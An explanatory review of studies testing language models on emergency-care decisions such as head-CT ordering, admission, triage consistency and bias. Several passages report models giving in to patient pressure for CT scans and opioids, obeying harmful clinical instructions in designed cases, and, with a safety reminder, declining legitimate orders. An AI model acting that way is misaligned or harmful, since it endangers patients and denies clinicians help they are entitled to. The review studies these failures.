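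### Advice for 127 adults whom the Canadian rule had flagged

*Evaluation of ChatGPT-5 for CT Imaging*, by Lampros and colleagues, covers 127 adults with mild head injury at a university hospital in Ioannina, Greece. Doctors had found all of them positive on the Canadian CT Head Rule, scanned them and requested a neurosurgical consultation. The scans showed a bleed, a bruise on the brain or a skull fracture in 73 patients (57.5%). The team entered each patient's clinical findings into ChatGPT-5.1, mostly as yes-or-no values, and asked whether it would recommend a head CT.

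ChatGPT recommended a scan for 115 of the adults and no scan for 12. Five of those 12 had an injury on the scan. Its sensitivity was therefore 93.2% (68 of 73), and its specificity was 13.0% (7 of 54).

Lampros and colleagues describe this as comparable to the Canadian rule. But the patients were selected because the rule recommended a scan, so any tool that nearly always recommends one will look comparable. Among 12 patients picked at random from the 127, about seven would have been injured, so ChatGPT's five is little better than chance.

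The rule should, by design, have flagged all 127 patients. When the team reapplied it to the recorded findings, it flagged 122 and missed two of the injured patients, whose symptoms had changed after the first examination. At least seven of ChatGPT's 12 "no scan" answers therefore contradicted the rule as the team applied it to the same data. When the team asked ChatGPT to explain its answers, ChatGPT cited established rules, including the Canadian one, but such an explanation is weak evidence of how the model reached its answers.

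The rule may not have applied to all these patients. It requires loss of consciousness, memory loss or disorientation, which the team recorded in 39, 44 and 21 patients respectively. Even if no patient had more than one of these, 23 had none. A few of ChatGPT's "no scan" answers may therefore have been for patients the rule does not cover.

Lampros and colleagues deliberately included only patients the rule had flagged for a scan. They argue that a patient the rule clears has about a 99% chance of a normal scan, so there is little left to decide. The rule flags many uninjured patients, and a second tool that could safely spare some of them a scan would be useful. To be safe, nearly everyone the tool clears would have to be uninjured, but five of the 12 patients ChatGPT cleared had injuries.

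The team does not report whether any of the five needed treatment. Both small skull fractures and large bleeds counted as injuries in this study. Injuries that need no urgent treatment can still matter. Calgary EM's *PECARN Minor Head Injury and Blunt Abdominal Injury Rule* (2025), an appraisal of the 2024 validation, raises the question of whether finding them would change discharge advice and rehabilitation.

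### Predicting an injury instead of recommending a scan

The Greek team also asked ChatGPT whether each patient had an injury inside the skull. In one prompt, they told it to apply its "clinical judgment as an emergency department physician", and in the other, to use a rule-based approach and predefined clinical criteria, without naming any. Two neurosurgery consultants and two residents answered the same question from the same recorded findings. The consultants split the patients between them, as did the residents. The team also built a logistic regression model, a standard statistical method that gives each finding a weight and adds up the weights.

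| Source of the prediction | Injured adults identified (of 73) | Uninjured adults identified (of 54) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT as emergency physician | 34 (46.6%) | 35 (64.8%) |
| ChatGPT applying rules | 67 (91.8%) | 12 (22.2%) |
| Consultants | 52 (71.2%) | 36 (66.7%) |
| Residents | 50 (68.5%) | 35 (64.8%) |
| Regression model | 55 (75.3%) | 39 (72.2%) |

A sensitivity of 46.6% would be dangerously low for a tool that decides who gets a scan, but this figure comes from asking whether the patient had an injury, not whether to scan. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 20% chance of a bleed would answer "no" to the first question and still order a CT. For the same reason, the consultants' 71.2% does not mean they would send home three in ten injured patients. When asked about scanning, ChatGPT flagged 68 of the 73 injured patients.

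Changing the prompt mainly changed how often ChatGPT answered "yes". It predicted an injury in 53 of the 127 patients when prompted to act as a physician and in 109 when prompted to apply rules. Its ability to tell injured from uninjured patients barely changed, with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 55.7% with the physician prompt and 57.0% with the rules prompt. Guessing would score 50%. The consultants scored about 69%, the residents 67% and the regression model 74%. The regression model was probably tested on the same patients used to fit it, which would give it an advantage.

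Lampros and colleagues call the rules prompt's high sensitivity their main finding and suggest the prompt could serve as a cautious screening aid. That is hard to accept, because answering "injured" for every patient would have had a sensitivity of 100%. The rules prompt cleared 18 patients, six of whom were injured.

Wording had a similar effect in another 2026 study, in which Tu and colleagues used GPT-5 to predict deaths after traumatic brain injury. *Prompting and Thresholds Shift GPT TBI Mortality Triage*, a summary on HealthManagement.org, concludes that the choice of prompt and cut-off affects the risk of error enough that it needs formal oversight. A hospital that rewrites a tested prompt therefore cannot assume the published sensitivity still holds.

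The consultants' answers differed from the model's answers to the physician prompt mostly in patients with headache, memory loss or disorientation, which the consultants gave more weight. The consultants did not see the patients. A doctor at the bedside can also notice that someone is slow to answer or getting drowsier, so the study may underestimate what doctors can do.

### What happens when a study leaves out patients who looked well

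Both studies included only patients whom doctors had chosen to scan. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe two kinds of bias that can result. Spectrum bias arises when a study covers only part of the range of patients, such as those at high risk. Partial verification bias arises when only some patients get the test that establishes whether they have the condition, and those with a positive result on the tool under study are more likely to get it. According to both Pavlou and colleagues and *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a 2023 review, leaving out the unverified patients makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low.

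In both studies doctors, not ChatGPT, decided who got a scan, but they relied on many of the same findings that the researchers later gave to the model, so the effect should be similar. Most of the patients who went without a scan were uninjured people with few findings, whom almost any tool would clear, so leaving them out lowers specificity. A few may have had an injury with hardly any symptoms, and leaving them out raises sensitivity because a tool is likely to miss such injuries.

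In the Turkish study, including the 647 unscanned children could change the specificity substantially. Assuming none of them had a bad outcome, it would rise from 41% to 70% if ChatGPT had cleared them all, or fall to 21% if it had advised scanning them all. ChatGPT may well have advised many unnecessary scans, because it recommended CT for 232 of the 396 children in the study with low-energy injuries, such as a fall on level ground.

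If ChatGPT and PECARN had each cleared 80% of the unscanned children, ChatGPT's specificity would have been 60% and PECARN's 48%. PECARN's specificity would then be close to the 42% to 52% in the 2024 validation, and ChatGPT's lead would shrink from 23 percentage points to 12.

The unscanned children probably matter less for sensitivity, because few of them are likely to have come to harm. If three had, and ChatGPT would have cleared all three, its sensitivity would drop from 90.9% to 89.0%.

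If 1% of children were injured, about the share in the 2024 validation, and ChatGPT's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, its positive predictive value would fall from 24.5% to 1.5% and its negative predictive value would rise from 95.5% to 99.8%.

Cesur and colleagues chose outcomes such as surgery and intensive care partly so that their results would not depend on imaging alone. They could therefore have kept many of the 647 children, since hospitals record operations and intensive care stays whether or not a child had a CT at the first visit. In Pavia, Savioli and colleagues similarly checked whether unscanned children had come back with delayed bleeding. Some children might have gone to another hospital, but a follow-up call could find most of them.

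The Greek study was even more selective. Kimoto, Ogura and colleagues (2026), in *External validation and extended application of four clinical decision rules*, studied adults with minor head injury at five emergency centres, including many who would not have qualified for the original studies of the rules. Of the 1,706 with complete data, 8.4% had an injury on the head scan, compared with 57.5% in Ioannina. The Greek study's requirement for a neurosurgical consultation may explain part of the difference, especially if doctors requested some consultations because of what the scan showed.

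Kimoto and colleagues found that the Canadian rule had a sensitivity of 91.1% and a specificity of 33.8%. In a group like theirs, a study of only rule-positive patients would leave out about 9% of the injured and a third of the uninjured. If ChatGPT had agreed with the rule that no one left out needed a scan, its sensitivity in the whole group would be 85% (0.911 × 0.932) instead of 93%, and its specificity would be 42% instead of 13%. The rule's sensitivity and specificity in the Greek study are close to 100% and 0% because of how the team chose the patients, so ChatGPT's results cannot be judged against them.

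The researchers also gave ChatGPT more organized and complete information than a tool in clinical use would get. Staff had already turned each patient's history and examination into a list of findings, and Cesur and colleagues excluded 53 children whose records lacked key items. A tool that reads notes would also make errors when extracting the findings. Neither team asked ChatGPT about the same patient more than once to see whether the answer changed.

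### Other injuries and a fairer test

No published study appears to have asked a current model whether to scan each patient in a large head-injury group that includes patients doctors did not scan. Xiang and colleagues came closest when they tried a plain GPT-4o prompt on synthetic notes, but that model is old and also had to choose among 15 rules.

No study seems to have tested a model's decisions about whether to scan real patients with neck injuries. *Performance of ChatGPT versus spine surgeons* (Taka, Sebt and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with surgeons as a consultant for emergency departments, but not on whether to scan particular patients. Studies of ankle injuries have given models short written cases and asked for a diagnosis or a referral, not whether the patient needs an X-ray.

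Neck injuries are hard to study because they are rare. Kimoto and colleagues found only 14 on the neck scans of their 1,706 patients. To show with 95% confidence that a tool misses fewer than 5% of neck injuries, researchers would have to test it on about 60 of them without it missing any, which would take more than 7,000 patients like these.

Researchers could run a much better test for head injuries in children without recruiting anyone. The 2024 validation recorded the PECARN findings for 19,999 children, whether or not they were scanned. A team with access to those records could give the findings to a current model and count how many of the 212 children with important brain injuries it would miss, and for how many of the other 19,787 it would recommend a scan. Comparing those counts with PECARN's would show whether the model's flexibility is worth giving up the rule.

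## Unnecessary scans and over-treatment across emergency visits

Most emergency patients have not hit their heads, and a doctor who consults a model about all of them could order needless X-rays, hospital admissions and antibiotics as well as head CTs. *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations* (Williams, Miao and colleagues, 2024) is an early, large test of that risk on real notes. It tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, which are long out of date, but few later studies match its size or its use of ordinary emergency notes.

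### Three decisions at a San Francisco hospital

The team drew on 251,401 adult visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco, between 2012 and 2023. They gave the models only the history and examination sections of the first doctor's note and asked whether the patient should be admitted, have imaging (an X-ray, ultrasound, CT or MRI) or receive antibiotics. They marked an answer correct if it matched what happened at the real visit.

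For each question the team tested 10,000 visits, half with a "yes" answer, and then 1,000 visits in their natural proportions. A resident physician with two years of postgraduate training answered the same questions for the 1,000, from the same sections of the notes. The results for imaging were:

| Source of the advice | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients advised to have imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
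| Resident | 84% | 70% | 636 |
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 98% | 15% | 933 |
| GPT-4, plain question | 89% | 49% | 750 |
| GPT-4, told to suggest imaging only "if absolutely required" | 80% | 65% | 631 |
| GPT-4, same instruction, free to explain | 76% | 70% | 593 |
| GPT-4, same instruction, told to think step by step | 83% | 60% | 668 |

Sensitivity here is the share of imaged patients for whom the model also advised imaging, so it measures agreement with doctors rather than injuries found. The doctors had imaged 630 of the 1,000. With the plain question, GPT-4 would have advised imaging for 120 more. The larger sample gave almost the same result for that question, with 90% sensitivity and 46% specificity.

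The stricter wording eliminated GPT-4's excess scan recommendations but did not make it better at choosing which patients to scan. Its accuracy was 74% with each of the four prompts, compared with 79% for the resident. When the prompt let GPT-4 explain its answers, it matched the resident's specificity but recommended 46 fewer of the scans that doctors had ordered. Rewording the prompt had a similar effect in the Greek head-injury study.

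Over-treatment was far worse in admission decisions. The hospital admitted 238 of the 1,000 patients, while GPT-4 would have admitted 805 with the plain question and 649 with the best prompt. Some of this gap is probably unavoidable, because doctors also consider things the notes may not contain, such as whether anyone can look after the patient at home. But the resident, who had the same notes as GPT-4, would have admitted 230.

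Antibiotics don't fit the pattern. With the plain question, GPT-4 advised them for 223 patients, fewer than the resident's 238 but more than the 172 who received them at the hospital. Williams and colleagues describe both models as overly cautious, which is true of GPT-4 for imaging and admission but hardly for antibiotics. They also report that GPT-4 was more accurate than the resident on antibiotics (83% against 78%), though a program that never prescribed any would also have scored 83%.

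### What later models did

Nobody seems to have repeated this test with a current model. The closest recent work, *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), compares LLMs with physicians on written scenarios. Both decide whether a patient can manage at home, needs an in-person visit, or needs tests or referrals, and the scoring separates harm from "overburden". Most of the models were about as accurate as the physicians on the original scenarios. Several recommended self-care much less often than the physicians did, so the tendency towards more care remains, but it now varies a lot between models.

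*SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether models give in when a simulated emergency patient presses for treatment. The models agreed to 44% of requests for a CT scan and 27% of requests for opioids, and this difference held across model families and methods of persuasion. A tool that gives sensible advice on a written note might therefore do worse in conversation with a worried patient.

### Naming the guideline before choosing the scan

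Another design has the LLM classify the patient's case instead of choosing the scan. The American College of Radiology publishes Appropriateness Criteria, which list the suitable scans, if any, for 224 clinical situations called topics. In one survey, fewer than 1% of physicians turned to these criteria first when ordering a scan. In *Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases via language model alignment*, Yao, Chae and colleagues (2025) had an LLM name the topic that best fits the patient, then used ordinary code to look up the scan.

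They gave two reasons for this division of work. An LLM may be poor at choosing scans, which takes specialist knowledge, but good at recognising the kind of problem described. There is also often no single best scan to use as the correct answer, because expert doctors disagree and hospitals have different equipment, but reviewers can usually agree on a topic. The lookup also makes the advice easy to check, since a doctor can see the topic and read the guideline. An older system, *Clinical language search algorithm from free-text*, used embeddings to match imaging requests to the same criteria, much as CDR-Agent selects trauma rules.

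To test the idea, the team built RadCases, a set of 1,599 one-sentence patient summaries. Most (1,128) came from case reports in two medical journals, and the rest came from exam questions (170), GPT-3.5 (156) and real hospital notes from Boston (145). Two medical students labelled each summary with a topic, and two radiologists supervised them and settled disagreements. The team had started with 2,513 summaries but dropped 719 because the criteria gave no guidance on the patient's complaint, so a tool of this kind would not help many patients.

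Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better when it named a topic than when it chose a scan directly. Its imaging accuracy, the share of its recommended scans that the guideline considers appropriate, rose by at least 42% on each of the five parts of RadCases. Unnecessary and missed scans both fell. Asking the model to reason step by step made it better at naming topics but not at ordering scans, because a slightly wrong topic often leads to the right scan. For example, "Major Blunt Trauma" and "Penetrating Torso Trauma" call for the same X-rays.

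Other wrong topics matter more. *Evidence Is All You Need* (Yao, Chae and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, lists typical errors. Models invented symptoms and topics, and assigned adult topics to children. Assigning adult topics to children is the same kind of mistake as using the PECARN version for the wrong age group.

The lookup can cause unnecessary scans because many topics have several variants with different advice, and the team kept only one for each. For a suspected blood clot in the lung, the criteria recommend no imaging if the risk is low or intermediate and a D-dimer blood test is negative. The team kept the high-risk variant, so the code always recommends a scan for a suspected clot. A single entry for head injury would have the same flaw, because it could not distinguish patients who need a scan under a decision rule from those who don't.

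### Accuracy against clinicians

The team also compared the models with doctors on 117 emergency admissions in Boston. The models received each patient's history and vital signs. Two radiologists and two medical students agreed on the best imaging for each patient.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging accuracy | 58.0% | 61.5% | 39.3% |
| False-positive rate (needless imaging) | 6.90% | 6.90% | 7.76% |
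| False-negative rate (missed imaging) | 3.45% | 6.03% | 6.03% |
| Scans per patient | 1.83 | 1.54 | 1.41 |

The false-positive rates look low because Yao and colleagues divided by all patients rather than by those who needed no scan. Their figures imply that only 11 patients needed no scan. Claude would have scanned 8 of them and the clinicians scanned 9, so the false-positive rates by the usual definition are 73% and 82%. On the published measure, a program that scanned everybody would have had a false-positive rate of only 9.5% and would have missed nobody who needed a scan. The comparison therefore provides substantial evidence about choosing the right scan but almost none about avoiding unnecessary ones.

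Claude also recommended 30% more scans per patient than the clinicians ordered. This may overstate its tendency to recommend scans, because the lookup returns every suitable scan for a topic, including alternatives from which a doctor would choose only one.

In a separate experiment, 23 medical students and 7 resident physicians ordered imaging for 50 simulated patients. They chose from a menu of 1,150 scans and handled about one patient a minute. Each participant saw Claude's recommendation for a random half of the cases. Accuracy was 15.8% without the recommendations and 25.0% with them. After adjustment for the cases and the participants, the gain was 8.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 14.0).

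The tool helped people choose better scans, but there is no sign that it reduced unnecessary imaging. The rate of unnecessary imaging rose by 0.8 points and the rate of missed imaging fell by 1.9 points, and both changes could easily be chance. The result for unnecessary imaging therefore does not support Yao and colleagues' suggestion that the higher accuracy could save hundreds of dollars per patient by reducing low-value scans.

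### Why a model without a rule orders too much

One common explanation is that developers train models to avoid harmful answers, and a model that has learned to recommend seeing a doctor when in doubt may also recommend a scan. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it, for instance by comparing the same model before and after safety training. GPT-4 also recommended antibiotics sparingly, which counts against a general tendency to intervene.

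Another explanation is that the prompt does not mention that scans take time and money and expose patients to radiation. It also gives no threshold for scanning, so the model has to set its own. *SycoEval-EM* offers a related hypothesis, that models give less weight to the delayed and diffuse harms of a scan than to the immediate dangers of opioids.

Liu, Ding and colleagues tested the cost explanation directly in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), though on diabetes instead of emergency care. They gave four open models the records of 768 women and asked whether each woman's risk of developing diabetes was high or low. When the prompt didn't mention costs, the models flagged as high risk 88% to 98% of the women who developed diabetes, but also 51% to 72% of those who did not.

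The team then added a sentence saying how much worse one kind of error was than the other, with ratios from 20:1 to 1:20 and three different wordings. A model that uses this information properly should flag more women as misses are rated worse, and fewer as false alarms are rated worse. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording showed this pattern. Both involved large models and the original wording, and both models failed when the team rephrased the sentence. Most of the others responded to the size of the number, regardless of which error it described.

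Part of the problem may be that the prompt doesn't say how bad each error is, but adding this does not reliably fix it. Even a sentence saying that both errors were equally bad shifted all four models towards "low". The models were fairly small and answered without reasoning first, so a current model may use this information better. A hospital would still have to check this before relying on a prompt that says a missed bleed is 19 times as bad as a needless scan.

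The notes could also bias a model towards recommending scans, because they may record the reasons for scanning more fully than the reasons against it. Doctors often write or finish a note after deciding what to do, and those who have ordered a scan tend to record the findings that justify it. Those who decide against a scan may record the same worrying symptom but leave out what made it less worrying, such as how well the patient looked.

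No study here tested this by comparing notes written before and after the imaging order. But the resident in San Francisco read the same text as GPT-4 and recommended imaging for almost exactly as many patients as the doctors did. Late or one-sided notes may explain why the resident and GPT-4 both disagreed with the doctors about particular patients, but they can't by themselves explain why GPT-4 recommended more imaging than the resident.

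The best-supported explanation for unnecessary scans is the lack of a rule. Yao and colleagues found fewer of them when they used the guideline to make the final choice, with the same model and patients. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (2025) instead trains a model to follow the same criteria.

### How often doctors scan without need

Doctors also order unnecessary scans, so a tool's unnecessary scans should be compared with theirs. In 2019, doctors at one university-affiliated children's hospital ordered a head CT for 220 of 1,044 children with head injuries. About four in ten of those scans were of children for whom the PECARN rule recommends against CT (42% of scans in children under two and 38% in older children). Doctors scanned fewer than one in ten of all the children for whom the rule recommends against CT.

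Some of these scans may have been reasonable. Doctors were more likely to order a CT for children with changes in speech, an unsteady walk or dizziness, none of which PECARN lists by name. The scans showed a brain injury in twenty children, none of whom needed surgery.

Adults get many unnecessary scans as well. *Variability in head computed tomography use for minor head injury* found that emergency departments differed greatly in how often they scanned patients who had fallen from standing height. Departments that scanned more did not find bleeds in a larger share of their scans. In one Swedish region, doctors followed the Scandinavian head-injury guidelines in 56% of cases, and *Validation of the Scandinavian neurotrauma committee guidelines* estimates that following them more closely could cut unnecessary CT scans by 18%.

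AI tools should also be compared with paper checklists. *Reduction of computed tomography use* describes a general emergency department that introduced a checklist based on PECARN. The share of low-risk children who had a head CT fell from 22.6% to 1%, and the department missed no clinically important brain injuries. Other changes may have contributed, since this was a before-and-after comparison, and the Canadian trial of 2010 found no such reduction in adults. But an LLM could hardly improve on 1%, so in a department like this it would need to offer some other benefit, perhaps saving staff time.

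### When doctors' orders are a bad standard

Williams and colleagues scored the models against what doctors had done, which they acknowledge may not have been the best care. As with CDR-Bench, this method penalises a tool for advising against a needless scan. A tool that copied the doctors' decisions for the 1,044 children would score 100% for sensitivity, while one that gave exactly PECARN's advice would score only about 60%, because it would have advised against four in ten of the scans.

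The problem is worst where practice varies, because the same advice for the same patient would count as correct in one department and as an error in another that scans less. In Boston, the two models' orders overlapped with each other by 65.5% but with the clinicians' orders by about 10%. Both models would have failed badly if judged by the clinicians' orders, yet they followed the guideline more closely than the clinicians did.

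Using doctors' orders as the standard also limits how high a model can score, because doctors disagree with each other. When an attending emergency physician independently judged a tenth of the San Francisco sample, the two physicians agreed 79% of the time. GPT-4's 74% for imaging should therefore be compared with roughly 79%, not 100%.

Doctors' past orders are a reasonable standard for some purposes. A hospital that wants to predict how busy its scanners will be needs to know what doctors will order, even if some of those scans are unnecessary. The doctor's decision may also be the best available evidence of whether a patient needed admission, because it reflects circumstances that no guideline covers.

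Guidelines are a better standard for appropriate care. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* (Antonie, Ionescu and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes checking a model's antibiotic advice against explicit rules for responsible prescribing. But agreement with a guideline doesn't show whether patients came to harm, so researchers also need data on outcomes, which Cesur and colleagues used for head injuries. Researchers could save effort by following up mainly the patients for whom the tool and the doctor disagreed, since only those patients' outcomes can show which of the two gives better advice.

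## Whether the same patient gets the same answer

An LLM may give different advice about the same patient when it receives exactly the same text again, or when another doctor describes the same findings in other words. Its advice may also change because of a detail that should make no difference, such as the patient's insurance. Neither of the 2026 studies of ChatGPT and head injuries asked the model about the same patient twice, so we don't know how many of its answers would have changed.

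### Three tests and a worked example

To test repeatability, researchers run the same input twice and calculate the agreement rate, the share of patients who get the same answer both times. To test the effect of wording, they rewrite the notes without changing the facts. Some answers will match by luck in either test, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement rate − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

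For the third test, they add or swap one irrelevant detail and calculate the flip rate, the share of patients whose answer changes.

Suppose a tool advises on 100 patients with head injuries, and someone then rewords every note:

| | Reworded note: scan | Reworded note: no scan |
|---|---|---|
| Original note: scan | 5 | 5 |
| Original note: no scan | 5 | 85 |

The answers match for 90 of the 100 patients, so the agreement rate is 90% and the flip rate is 10%. But the tool recommends a scan for only 10% of patients each time, and two tools that each picked 10% at random would match for 82% of patients (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa reflects the problem better than the agreement rate does, because five of the ten patients who first got a recommendation to scan lost it when the wording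 changed. The total number of scans stayed at ten, so a hospital that tracked only totals would miss these changes.

Some of the ten changed answers might have occurred without any rewording. If the tool changes its answer for six patients when it runs again on the same text, the new wording may account for only about four of the ten. A test of wording or irrelevant details therefore needs repeat runs on identical text as its baseline.

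An LLM's answers vary between runs because it calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the chance that it recommends a scan is *p*, two runs disagree about the scan with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 2% when *p* is 0.99 but almost 50% when *p* is 0.55, so the answers that change are mostly those for borderline patients.

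A developer can remove most of this variation by making the model always choose the most likely token. The patient for whom "scan" had a probability of 0.55 then gets that advice nearly every time, but a small change of wording that lowers the probability to 0.45 reverses the advice just as consistently. Two doctors who describe the same patient in different words can therefore get different advice, even if the tool almost always repeats its answer when given identical text.

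### Triage records from Germany and Greece

The largest tests of consistency in emergency care concern triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency. Many departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, so they may deteriorate while they wait. Over-triage means rating a patient as more urgent than they are, which can delay care for sicker patients.

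Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, used the records of 16,107 adults who walked into a German emergency department between October 2023 and February 2024. They compared each model's ESI levels with those that specialised nurses had assigned, using a weighted form of kappa:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference in level) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

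The kappa used here squares the size of each error, so an error of two triage levels counts four times as much as an error of one. Kappa ranged from 0.18 to 0.75, and it rose above the moderate range only when the prompt led the model through the triage decision step by step. The team concluded that this kind of prompting seemed to matter more than a model's size or design. For the simpler choice between the emergency department and an urgent care practice, no model's kappa exceeded 0.30.

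In the repeat test, the team found substantial variability in 23% of cases. This variability matters most near the top of the scale, where a change from level 2 to level 3 could leave a seriously ill patient waiting.

The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to which answers to trust. They were systematically overconfident, with an expected calibration error of about 10 to 36 percentage points. This error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. For example, if a model gives ten answers with 90% confidence and six are right, the gap at that level is 30 points. A nurse who checked only the low-confidence answers would therefore miss many of the errors.

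Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, ran an even larger comparison at a university hospital in Thessaloniki. They turned 39,375 visits into short English descriptions with the patient's age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs. Seven models assigned each visit an ESI level, which the researchers compared with the level assigned on arrival by one of 25 emergency physicians.

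The team reports each model's average shift in level, but not separate rates of under-triage and over-triage. Both rates can be calculated from the published figures if every error was by exactly one level. DeepSeek's level, for example, differed from the physician's for 40.6% of patients and was 0.22 levels too urgent on average. Under that assumption, over-triage exceeds under-triage by 22 percentage points, so the rates are 31% for over-triage and 9% for under-triage.

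| Model | Weighted kappa | Same level as physician | Over-triage (estimate) | Under-triage (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.467 | 59.4% | 31% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | 43.6% | 47% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 | 48.0% | 49% | 3% |
| Qwen | 0.304 | 36.7% | – | – |
| Grok | 0.261 | 34.2% | – | – |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 | 39.5% | 43% | 17% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | 40.1% | 37% | 22% |

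The estimates are rough, because errors of two or more levels would change them in either direction. Qwen and Grok must have made some errors of that size, since their average shifts (0.67 and 0.74 levels) are larger than their shares of wrong answers. Those two probably over-triaged far more often than they under-triaged. (The study's abstract gives Claude Sonnet 4 the same kappa as DeepSeek, but the full results, including a direct comparison on the same patients, put it clearly lower.)

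All seven models tended to over-triage, but their advice on admission did not always err towards caution. GPT-5 Instant rated patients as slightly too urgent on average but identified fewer than 25% of those whom the physicians wanted to admit. Qwen identified about 79%, but it would also have admitted about 43% of the patients whom the physicians did not want to admit. The advice a patient gets can therefore depend heavily on which model the hospital's software uses, and if the supplier replaces that model, the hospital may in effect be using a new tool.

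The team excluded unusable answers, such as those that sent the patient to a clinic that does not exist. These ranged from 2.1% of cases for GPT-5 Thinking to 9.6% for DeepSeek, the model with the highest kappa. In a working department, staff would have to triage those patients themselves.

The models tested in Thessaloniki are no longer the newest, and the physicians' triage levels are an imperfect standard for judging them. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million visits in which staff gave the wrong level to about a third of the most urgent patients. The models may therefore have been right in some of the cases where they disagreed with the physicians.

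### One added detail in the record

Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas avoided this problem by judging the models on what happened to the patients. They used records from Stanford Medicine in California and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Massachusetts. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) reports that the team paired patients with similar severity on arrival. They then asked three open-source models which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate and should have priority. Only one patient in each pair later got worse, so each question had a correct answer.

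With neutral clinical information, all three models chose the right patient well above chance. The team then added one detail to that patient's summary and checked whether the model now preferred the other patient. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they tried 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons. Labeling the patient a frequent visitor to the emergency department reversed the choice in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and the label was harmful with every model and at both hospitals. A history of psychiatric emergencies reversed the choice in up to 9.5%.

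These are the highest rates for any model and hospital, and the effects varied a lot between models. Rerunning the models with no changes might also have reversed some of the choices. But the team also compared neutral and stigmatising versions of the same kind of detail, and the stigmatising version did more harm every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Random variation between runs should affect both versions about equally, so it cannot easily explain a consistent difference in one direction.

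Wording alone may not have caused the gap, because the paired phrases do not always state the same facts. One pair contrasts "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". The second patient has different medical risks, including overdose and infection, and a doctor should treat the two differently. The result is still worrying, because those risks hardly justify giving the patient lower priority. To isolate the effect of tone, researchers would need pairs such as "visits often" and "frequent flyer", which express different attitudes to the same fact.

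A frequent-visitor label might also help predict who will deteriorate. If frequent visitors deteriorate less often than other patients who look equally ill, a model that lowers their priority could be right more often overall but still give too low a priority to those who do deteriorate. The study design measures only these errors, because the label was always given to the patient who got worse.

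Race, language and insurance status did not cause consistent harmful shifts. A later experiment, *Disparity Laundering* by Xiaoyang Wang and colleagues, seems to contradict this for race. According to SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026), the researchers gave emergency cases to 20 small teams of AI models and added a word for the patient's race. In 57 of 60 runs, the teams rated patients as more urgent when the description included "Black", and in the other three there was no difference.

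Both results can be true, because a word that raises a patient's priority does not harm that patient and so would not count as a harmful shift in Jarrett's test. It may still harm patients who move down the queue as a result. Human triage has its own disparities, sometimes in the opposite direction. The five-million-visit study found that Black men were 41% more likely to be under-triaged than white women.

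Other people's opinions can also sway a model. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, cite a benchmark in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer assistant, was susceptible to this influence and under-triaged 51.6% of true emergencies. They found a safer pattern in OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians, so a hospital cannot assume that one product's weakness applies to another.

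### Unsafe instructions and a safety reminder

The instructions in a prompt can change a model's answer as much as the description of the patient can. For example, Lampros and colleagues' rules prompt doubled the share of injured adults whom ChatGPT identified. A team led by Mount Sinai in New York tested whether a short addition to the prompt could make models safer. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the experiment, which appeared in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026.

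Researchers gave 20 open-weight models prepared cases with an instruction that could lead to harm, and asked them to choose among safe and potentially harmful actions. In trauma care, such an instruction might be to remove a patient's neck collar before anyone has examined the neck. The experiment tested whether a model obeys an order it should question. A model can obey such an order even when it has the medical knowledge to recognize the danger. A reminder encouraged the models to verify the order or refer it to someone else when it conflicted with safety.

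A reminder reduced the rate at which the models chose a potentially harmful action from 16.6% to 10.1%, a relative reduction of about 40%. The rate fell for 19 of the 20 models.

The remaining 10.1% is the rate at which models made a harmful choice in cases designed to lead them into one. It does not mean that one patient in ten would come to harm. If one instruction in 200 in a real department were unsafe and the models behaved the same way, they would make a harmful choice on about one instruction in 2,000. Nobody knows the true share of unsafe instructions, and the paper does not claim to estimate the risk in working hospitals.

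The more than 10 million outputs came from 601 cases, and 501 of those were variants of 50 templates. Running the same cases many times gives a precise rate for those cases but adds no new clinical situations, so the result is less general than the number of outputs makes it look.

The reminder could also make a model too cautious, since Watanabe and colleagues' warning about disastrous mistakes made some models decline questions they could have answered. A hospital that adds a reminder should therefore count how often the model refuses or delays a legitimate order, as well as how often it follows a dangerous one.

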